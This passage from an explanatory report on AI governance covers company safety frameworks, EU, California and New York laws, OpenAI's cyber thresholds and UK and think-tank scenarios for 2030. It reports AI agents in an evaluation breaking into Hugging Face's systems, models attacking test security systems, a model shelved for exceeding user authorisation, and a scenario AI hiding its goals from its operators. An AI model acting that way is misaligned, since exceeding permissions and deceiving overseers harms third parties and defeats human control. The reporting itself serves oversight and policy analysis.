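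| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI tracks an area in this way only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

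Anthropic's policy used a series of safety levels, each with stricter protections than the last. In May 2025 the company applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Applying protections before a capability is proven makes sense because the proof may take a developer months, and the model could do harm in the meantime.

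### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety duties of companies that sign it. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code.

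A signatory to the Code must write scenarios showing how each systemic risk it has identified could lead to harm. It must also define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each. Finally, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must explain its assumptions.

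A developer's best model might help skilled attackers but be unable to attack a well-defended network alone. If the developer defines attacking such a network alone as its next tier and expects to reach that tier between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, the safeguards should be ready by mid-2027. If a model reaches the tier in January 2027 instead, the European Commission's AI Office can ask why the estimate was wrong and what the developer did when it found out.

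CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that setting the tiers in advance prevents a company from loosening its standards just before a release. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers could get the same test results and only one would have to hold its model back.

The Code also requires companies to assess risks that they might prefer to leave out. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk in its framework in April 2025. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. But OpenAI also signed the Code, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

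California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train very large models and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack that killed 200 people could therefore count as catastrophic in California but fall well below what OpenAI's framework calls severe. In May 2026, OpenAI published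 a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it close to California's SB 53. Both laws require developers to write a plan and be honest about it. Neither bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have.

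| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; Commission can fine from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Thresholds | Developer sets measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Developer sets its own | Developer sets its own |
| Estimate of when a model will reach the next tier | Required | Not required | Not required |
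| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

California's largest fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a smaller share for bigger companies. Publicity may matter more than the fine. The California Legislature also barred developers from retaliating against employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information independent of the company's own reports.

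### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold

In December 2023, OpenAI wrote that a model would reach its Critical threshold for cyber capability if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. A model would also qualify if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Read literally, the first condition was almost impossible to meet, since no test could cover all software.

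In April 2025 OpenAI changed the wording of a threshold from "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model could reach the new threshold more easily, so the company's safeguards would apply sooner.

OpenAI also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In 2023 it said it would release only models whose risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those whose remaining risk was high or lower. The 2025 version drops this scale and allows OpenAI to release even a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

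By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as the first to do so. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

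On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

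One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI must have used judgment as well as test scores, and it erred on the side of caution. The evidence came mainly from OpenAI itself, though Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has provided some outside support by assessing a later model's findings. In November OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla classified as highly serious.

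OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had deployed broadly. OpenAI at first restricted the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further safeguards for requests that Astra fails to refuse, including software that monitors conversations and extra limits on risky accounts. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

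Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how "halt" is read. The company stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. It could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, so the duty to halt had ended. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the 2025 framework left the Critical standard for safeguards to be written later. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still working on the new version on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's September announcement still linked to the April 2025 update.

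The threshold nevertheless seems to have changed what OpenAI did. The company slowed a valuable product and limited who could use its strongest functions. It is hard to judge how much of this the threshold caused, because something else had frightened the company in July.

### What the thresholds missed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved.

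The break-in happened during testing, but most of OpenAI's safeguards concerned what customers might do with a model. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers remove many of its restrictions and give it powerful tools, which creates some of the danger they are trying to measure. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had suitable safeguards but had not applied them to this test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools.

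The thresholds also measured what a model could do, whereas the incident depended on what the agents tended to do. A highly capable model that stays within its instructions may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't. OpenAI later built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted the attack in 56 percent of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. But OpenAI designed this test after the incident, and a model that behaves well in one simulated setting may behave differently elsewhere.

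OpenAI had partly foreseen the problem. Its 2025 framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills might get past the barriers around it, which would make every other risk harder to track. But the warning applies to models that can also act alone for long periods, an ability called "long-range autonomy". OpenAI had marked that ability for further research and set no threshold for it, so the warning was not tied to a rule that anyone had to follow.

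After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

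The next model failed for a different reason. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the company had shelved it after internal tests. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

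OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest cyber threshold, because it judged the safeguards good enough. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The 2025 framework allows for this to some extent, since it lists reliable obedience to instructions among the ways to show that a model is safe to release, but it gives no figure for how reliable a model must be. If OpenAI had chosen a figure beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it applied the same standard to both models.

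### Vague promises and companies that judge themselves

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

They also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best practice in the group on each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54 percent overall.

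| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance. Companies could close much of it without new science, since other industries already have internal auditors and senior risk officers. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Analysing the risks of future AI is harder, and even the best practices combined scored only 39 percent.

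Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk not already listed, and safeguards against losing control of a model were far less developed than other safeguards. Seven months after the evaluation, the Hugging Face break-in exposed weaknesses of this kind at OpenAI, although one incident cannot validate the scoring system.

The scores have limits. A company may do more or less than it has written down. Companies get credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, and scoring involves personal judgment. The researchers also work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better risk management, and one of them helped write the standard they used. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The comparison with the peer ceiling avoids this difference in experience because it measures companies against what their rivals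 already promise.

Many of the low scores come from vague wording. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depend on words such as "severe", and plans to pause that a company "may consider". A company could keep such a promise without ever pausing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly argues that the document is a weak commitment because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

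The wording of a safety framework matters once a law makes it binding, as a dispute in California shows. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

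OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The framework's table includes this condition in the column describing the risk but not in the column listing the safeguards, so it gives some support to both readings. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

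Other companies can learn from this case, even though it concerned an earlier model than Astra. OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A strict regulator might even lead companies to write vaguer promises, because it is harder to show that a vague promise has been broken.

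Outside evaluators could help, but OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing only if the company decides that a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. These arrangements may work well when a delay would do the company little harm, but when the harm would be serious, accountability requires someone who can impose consequences.

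### When competitors do not wait

OpenAI's framework says that the company may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The argument is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm when attackers can easily use another. This is reasonable in a single case, but companies that apply it repeatedly could keep weakening their safeguards. Suppose that one company's safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks and a rival's stop 80 percent. The first company could let its figure fall to 85 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The rival might then feel free to drop to 75 percent. OpenAI's other conditions are supposed to prevent such a slide,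 but OpenAI also judges whether it has met them.

Anthropic made a larger change with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Under version 3, it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

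Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Even after testing, it was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and it thought no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

These reasons are serious, because if one company's pause barely slows the field, the company loses influence and the public gains little. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The change supports the earlier suspicion about promises that no outsider can enforce.

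OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence to the contrary, since the company slowed down while its rivals continued. But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay of a year, and OpenAI was also recovering from a public failure. Anthropic said at the time that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

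Revising a threshold can also be sensible, as when OpenAI improved its unworkable 2023 definition of Critical. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish each change and the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell a correction from a weakening. A common threshold in law would reduce the pressure further, because no company would lose customers to a rival with a looser one. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all let each company set its own threshold. A government that set the threshold itself would need its own experts to test the models, and the means to act when a model crossed it.

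## The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030

A capability threshold deals with one model at a time. A government also has to plan for jobs, public services and relations with other countries, which depend on what AI can do, who controls it and how people use it. GO-Science, the office that advises British ministers on science, has written five scenarios for 2030 that combine these factors, and it wants all departments to plan with the same set. It wrote the first version quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and replaced it in June 2026.

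### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how officials built the first version of the scenarios. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme |
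|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with people overseeing each response | Early AGI that acts without people and improves itself |
| Access | Large technology companies control most systems | Start-ups and open-source developers run many systems |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace with AI | AI runs some critical systems although safety methods lag behind |
| Use | People and businesses use AI in many daily tasks | Few attractive products, and a wary public |
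| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, and conflict increases |

Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The officials admitted that limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes was unrealistic, but they needed a manageable number of combinations. They dropped those that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The officials then restored the detail that the either-or choices had left out by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty and writing a full story for it.

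They used morphological analysis, a method for searching through many factors at once, to decide which combinations to drop. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine. The planner takes the possible outcomes two at a time and asks whether both could happen in the same world. If not, the planner drops every combination that contains the pair.

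In an invented example with three uncertainties, the planner decides that hospitals and banks would never rely heavily on AI systems that often escape human control.

| Do AI systems stay under control? | How much do people rely on them? | Do countries cooperate? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly | Heavily | Yes | Keep |
| Mostly | Heavily | No | Keep |
| Mostly | Lightly | Yes | Keep |
| Mostly | Lightly | No | Keep |
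| Often not | Heavily | Yes | Drop |
| Often not | Heavily | No | Drop |
| Often not | Lightly | Yes | Keep |
| Often not | Lightly | No | Keep |

Six of the eight combinations remain, and the planner did not have to consider cooperation. With five uncertainties, ruling out the same pair of outcomes would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2^3 = 8 ways. Four well-chosen exclusions can cut the 32 combinations to 13, so a government that makes a few judgments about pairs may never consider many of the possible futures.

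Those judgments can be wrong, because a third factor may make an unlikely pair plausible. The experts in 2023 thought that unsafe AI fitted best with low use, since people and businesses would be unlikely to trust it, and none of that year's five scenarios combined low safety with high use. But in Take-Off, one of the 2026 scenarios, AI is at the most insecure end of the scale and adoption is high. An arms race leads the United States and China to rush AI into critical systems, and the leading system hides its real goals from the people who run it. A planner who had ruled out that pair at the start would have missed the most dangerous scenario in the set. Before excluding a pair, it is worth looking for a pressure or deception that could bring the two outcomes together.

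### What changed in 2026

GO-Science revised the scenarios with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department. It rewrote the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, because a country could use AI everywhere and still lose few jobs. That made six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 possible profiles. The five scenarios have these scores:

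| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, although its narrative has 3.)

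In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market falls, and legal worries and public opposition limit what people let AI do. In Open Frontier, progress slows just as much, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, so businesses and criminals both get powerful tools cheaply. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and the economy booms while people stay involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable but replaces many of those people. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and nobody can be sure of controlling it.

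A score of 1 still represents some improvement, because the scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, and it considers a complete standstill implausible. At a capability score of 1, AI writes nearly all computer code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but it still struggles with open-ended work and needs occasional help. At an adoption score of 1, people use AI widely but give it little freedom to act. A department that wants to explore what would happen if AI stopped improving in 2026 would have to write its own scenario.

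Part of Slow Burn, the lowest path, already looks dated. GO-Science describes AI in 2030 as completing software tasks that would take an expert days, and GPT-6 Astra had roughly reached that level on METR's tests by November 2026. Slow Burn could still happen, because it depends much more on reliability, open-ended work and public trust than on well-defined software tasks. But given this progress, a minister shouldn't treat it as a forecast of weak AI.

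The middle path, in which AI completes tasks that take a person a month or longer, may be cautious about software too. GO-Science cites a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of about seven months. If that pace held until January 2030, 47 months later, the time horizon would be:

12 × 2^(47/7) ≈ 1,260 hours

That is about seven months of full-time work. GO-Science says it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark. But a single capability score does not show how uneven AI's abilities are, whereas the OECD's capability profiles rate different abilities separately.

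GO-Science says it used the same methodology as in 2023, but it describes the elimination and the vote only for the 2023 scenarios. It probably revised those scenarios instead of searching the new profiles, since four of the five new scenarios have a close predecessor and GO-Science explains why it changed some of their scores. For example, it lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 to show a slowdown. It added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities.

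A fresh search would have been laborious but possible. Six uncertainties form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of scores, so experts would have had to judge 375 combinations to filter all 15,625 profiles. Without one, users can't tell whether GO-Science considered a missing future implausible or never looked at it.

The scenarios leave out some important futures. Every scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score of 4 or 5, although GO-Science accepts that laws, habits or limited access could hold back the use of very capable AI. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 also has the worst scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails in that scenario, a department won't know whether rapid progress, unsafe AI or international rivalry caused the failure. The 2023 set was better in this respect because it included both an unsafe and a fairly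 safe scenario with very capable AI. Users of the new set can make the same distinction by changing one score at a time, for instance by testing the policy again with Take-Off's security score set to 4.

### Two economies with the same AI

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so comparing them shows how much depends on everything else.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
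|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3: AI can do most tasks of a remote worker | 3: the same, from 2029 |
| Access | 3: several US companies lead, and open models partly catch up | 1: two US companies dominate, and open models are about 18 months behind |
| Security | 5: AI generally behaves as intended, and defences stop most large attacks | 4: AI generally behaves as intended, but serious misuse continues |
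| Adoption | 4: about half of businesses use AI, and people review its work | 5: most businesses use AI, and it completes whole projects |
| Job losses | 2: unemployment is stable and many new jobs appear | 4: unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs |
| Cooperation | 5: allies share safety standards, though some countries may be cheating | 1: Britain depends on American technology and has little bargaining power |

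In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. Most firms use AI to produce more with the staff they have, so wages rise and workers spend more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate any job that staff can do remotely. Wages fall, people spend less, and much of the profit goes to companies abroad. Together, these effects cancel nearly all the growth that such capable AI should bring. A finance ministry therefore could not predict from AI's capabilities alone whether 2030 would bring a boom or a budget crisis.

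The economics here are disputable. More people lose their jobs in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy, yet the economy grows rapidly because spending by the rich and an investment boom offset the fall in ordinary workers' spending. GO-Science acknowledges that automation's effects on productivity and growth are uncertain, and further modelling is under way. Until that is finished, a cautious ministry would test its tax forecasts under both scenarios, with and without the extra spending by the rich.

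### Testing one policy in five worlds

GO-Science suggests that officials stress-test a policy by asking what would help or hinder it in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or change. They then look for changes useful in more than one scenario.

Suppose a department wants to pay for six-month courses for office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. Most of the courses would teach people to check and manage AI systems. The plan assumes that people lose jobs they already have, that new jobs managing AI exist, and that the budget can cover everyone who applies.

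| Scenario | What happens to the plan | What the department might change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Firms hire fewer juniors, and people who never had a job do not qualify | Admit people looking for a first job |
| Open Frontier | Banks and technology firms lay off staff, most of whom find worse-paid work; few well-paid AI jobs appear | Teach other skills too, and top up wages for a time |
| Augmented Growth | Many jobs in managing AI appear, and the plan works | Admit people who still have jobs |
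| Transformation Economy | Applications surge while income tax receipts fall | Teach care work and trades, and secure the money early |
| Take-Off | People can add little to AI's office work, so most of the courses lead nowhere | Teach care work and trades, and prepare income support |

The original plan works as intended in only one scenario. Admitting first-time job seekers helps in at least three, because entry-level hiring in many sectors also collapses in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Letting the grants cover training in care work or trades costs little now and would matter a great deal in the two scenarios with the heaviest job losses. The department can make both changes without deciding which scenario it expects.

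It also needs a signpost. GO-Science asks users what they would measure to tell which future is approaching. The department could agree to review the courses if fewer than half of those who finish them find work within six months. A rate that low would be a sign of weak demand for the skills it teaches, whatever the cause.

After testing the plan in the five worlds, officials can add a shock, which GO-Science suggests could be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. For example, if the courses used AI tutors, officials could ask what would happen if the United States restricted foreign access to its best models. They might then decide to keep some human teachers under contract.

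GO-Science describes job losses in its scenarios with words such as "considerable" and "widespread", so each department has to supply its own numbers. If one ministry assumes that 300,000 people lose their jobs in Transformation Economy and another assumes a million, they will make incompatible plans for the same scenario. Departments could avoid this by agreeing on a few common figures for each scenario.

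### A health department and 32 members of the public

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios, but it describes only one case in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them to look for weaknesses in its strategies and for actions that would work in several futures. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. For example, it used "access" to mean whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and whom the system would then depend on.

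The department chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each further into the future. It examined how each would affect patients, staff, equality, and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, coded the transcripts by theme and revised the scenarios.

This is a careful adaptation, but leaving out the two slow scenarios was risky. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care. A hospital that had cut its clerical staff because it expected capable AI could then be short of both staff and usable software. GO-Science does not report whether the health department changed any policy as a result, so the case shows how officials can use scenarios but not whether doing so improved their decisions.

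The public had a small part in the first set of scenarios. The Government Office for Science and the government's data ethics centre hired a research company, Thinks, which brought together 32 people in three places. Each attended one workshop in person and one online. They discussed how much weight to give to AI's safety, capability and use, and to constraints on it, including laws. They then looked for risks and opportunities in the five scenarios.

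The participants agreed that safety mattered most and were willing to accept less capable AI to get it. They regarded job losses as inevitable and expected older people to suffer most. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which progress is slow, because, as one participant put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some thought this scenario would be ideal, though others hoped for more capable AI once it was safe.

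The 32 participants were too few to represent the country, and the material pushed them toward worry because officials had deliberately left out largely favourable futures. The officials told them about this omission. But the participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios. The Government Office for Science called for much larger public discussions to follow. For the 2026 revision, it describes expert reviews and workshops with officials, but no new public discussion.

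Participants also questioned the economics of a 2023 scenario in which businesses prospered as they automated work. They asked how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. This was a good objection, and it required no expertise in AI. In the scenario's 2026 successor, Transformation Economy, falling wages and weak spending do hold back growth, though there is no evidence that the workshops prompted this change.

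### Why the scenarios leave out British policy and probabilities

The scenarios include no new action by the UK government, an approach the officials call "policy off". This gives departments a baseline for testing policies, like a control group in an experiment. If a scenario already included a strict British law on AI, a department testing that law could not see what difference it made.

The drawback of leaving out government responses is that the scenarios become unrealistic. The Government Office for Science itself finds it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The omission also makes every future look worse than it might be, which may lead readers to overestimate the dangers of AI or the need for their own policy. And because each department adds its policy to a scenario in which the government does nothing else, none of them sees how the policies would interact.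 For example, the retraining courses above might need far less money if the Treasury had already given firms a tax break for keeping staff.

GO-Science doesn't follow the rule completely. In Augmented Growth, safety standards shared by the EU and the Five Eyes countries help keep AI secure. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the scenario seems to assume that the government negotiated and joined the standards. Capable AI also transforms public services in two scenarios, which would be unlikely unless ministers paid for it. A department that wants a true baseline has to find and remove such assumptions.

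GO-Science gives no probabilities either. It aims to prepare officials for several futures, and if they were given percentages, they might prepare only for the most likely one. But money is limited, and some decisions depend on how likely a scenario is. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and would save £1 billion, but only in Take-Off. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5 percent, since 0.05 × £1 billion = £50 million.

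An official who approves or rejects that safeguard is judging the odds, even if no one writes the judgment down. The health department arguably made such a judgment when it set aside the slow scenarios. Planners disagree about whether scenarios should be assigned probabilities, but a department that uses scenarios to set priorities could at least record its own estimates so that others can challenge them. It will also have to work out which powers and staff it would need in each scenario, because the scenarios do not specify them.

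### Two axes and ten endings

*The future of AI*, a 2025 set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, has a simpler structure based on two questions. The first is whether AI that automates research makes progress fast or progress remains gradual. The second is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. The five main scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

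The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used the two questions to present the scenarios but built them from more factors. It says it chose morphological analysis because two axes were too few. It reduced a list of 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. These questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories, which 20 outside experts helped to revise.

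Some of the exclusions are debatable. The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can speed up AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise give AI such priority. This removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Yet governments can race because of what they fear a technology will do. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles because they believed the Soviet Union was ahead, when it was actually behind.

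The team also dropped futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, which it considered possible but less relevant to policy. A planner who tested a ban on open models against only the remaining combinations would see the harm the ban prevents but miss much of the benefit that would be lost. The finished stories partly make up for this, since open models keep AI cheap and widely available in one ending of Plateau.

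That scenario has two endings, which share the same events until mid-2027. Good training data runs short, investors lose interest, and a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the new system is only slightly better than earlier ones. AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt, and useful products keep spreading.

In the second ending, the bet succeeds. A rival publishes a similar model with protections against misuse, but outsiders have removed them by December 2027. Criminals then use the uncensored copies to attack small firms and local governments. The US, the EU and China hastily ban the publication of large models, but it is too late to recall the copies. Policymakers would have needed to decide on rules for open models before the training run finished, when nobody knew which ending was coming. Helping small firms with their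 cyber defences would have been useful in both endings.

Unlike the British scenarios, the stories include government responses, so readers can see what a late ban achieves. But anyone who wants to test a different law must first remove the one already in the story. Events can also contradict dated stories sooner. In Plateau, progress had levelled off by late 2026, whereas METR's measurements were still rising steeply that November. The British scenarios mostly describe the state of the world in 2030, which makes them harder to check before then.

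The Centre for Future Generations left job losses out of its nine questions because it thought they would largely follow from how independently AI can work. That assumption could mislead a labour ministry, because unemployment stays stable in one of the two British scenarios with equally capable AI and reaches recession levels in the other.

A scenario has to be remembered to influence a decision, and a map with two axes is easy to remember. Officials can sketch it in a meeting, quickly place a news story on it and argue about which way the world is moving. Few people could do that with six scores, let alone nine yes-or-no answers.

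The Centre's four-box map is easy to remember because it shows only two uncertainties. If there are six uncertainties with two outcomes each, every box still contains 2^4 = 16 combinations of the other four. Slow Burn and Open Frontier would share a box, since progress is gradual and several developers compete in both. But AI attacks outpace defences in only one of them, and a cybersecurity agency needs to plan for that difference. At least two of the Centre's own five scenarios must also share a box.

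A two-axis grid can also have a nearly empty box if the two factors tend to move together. If GO-Science had used only capability and adoption, for example, it would have had trouble filling the box for very capable AI that few people use, and might have dropped it. A team can get some of both advantages by building its scenarios from many factors, as the Centre did, and then choosing two axes to explain them. Those axes should suit the decision being made. Pace and concentration suit a competition regulator, while a labour ministry would learn more from adoption and job losses.

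## The OECD's four paths for AI capabilities to 2030

The British scenarios cover jobs, alliances and public opinion as well as AI, so a planner who disputes the economics of one scenario has to separate out the economics before using the rest. In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a set of scenarios that covers only AI capabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It is a working paper and does not represent the official views of OECD member governments.

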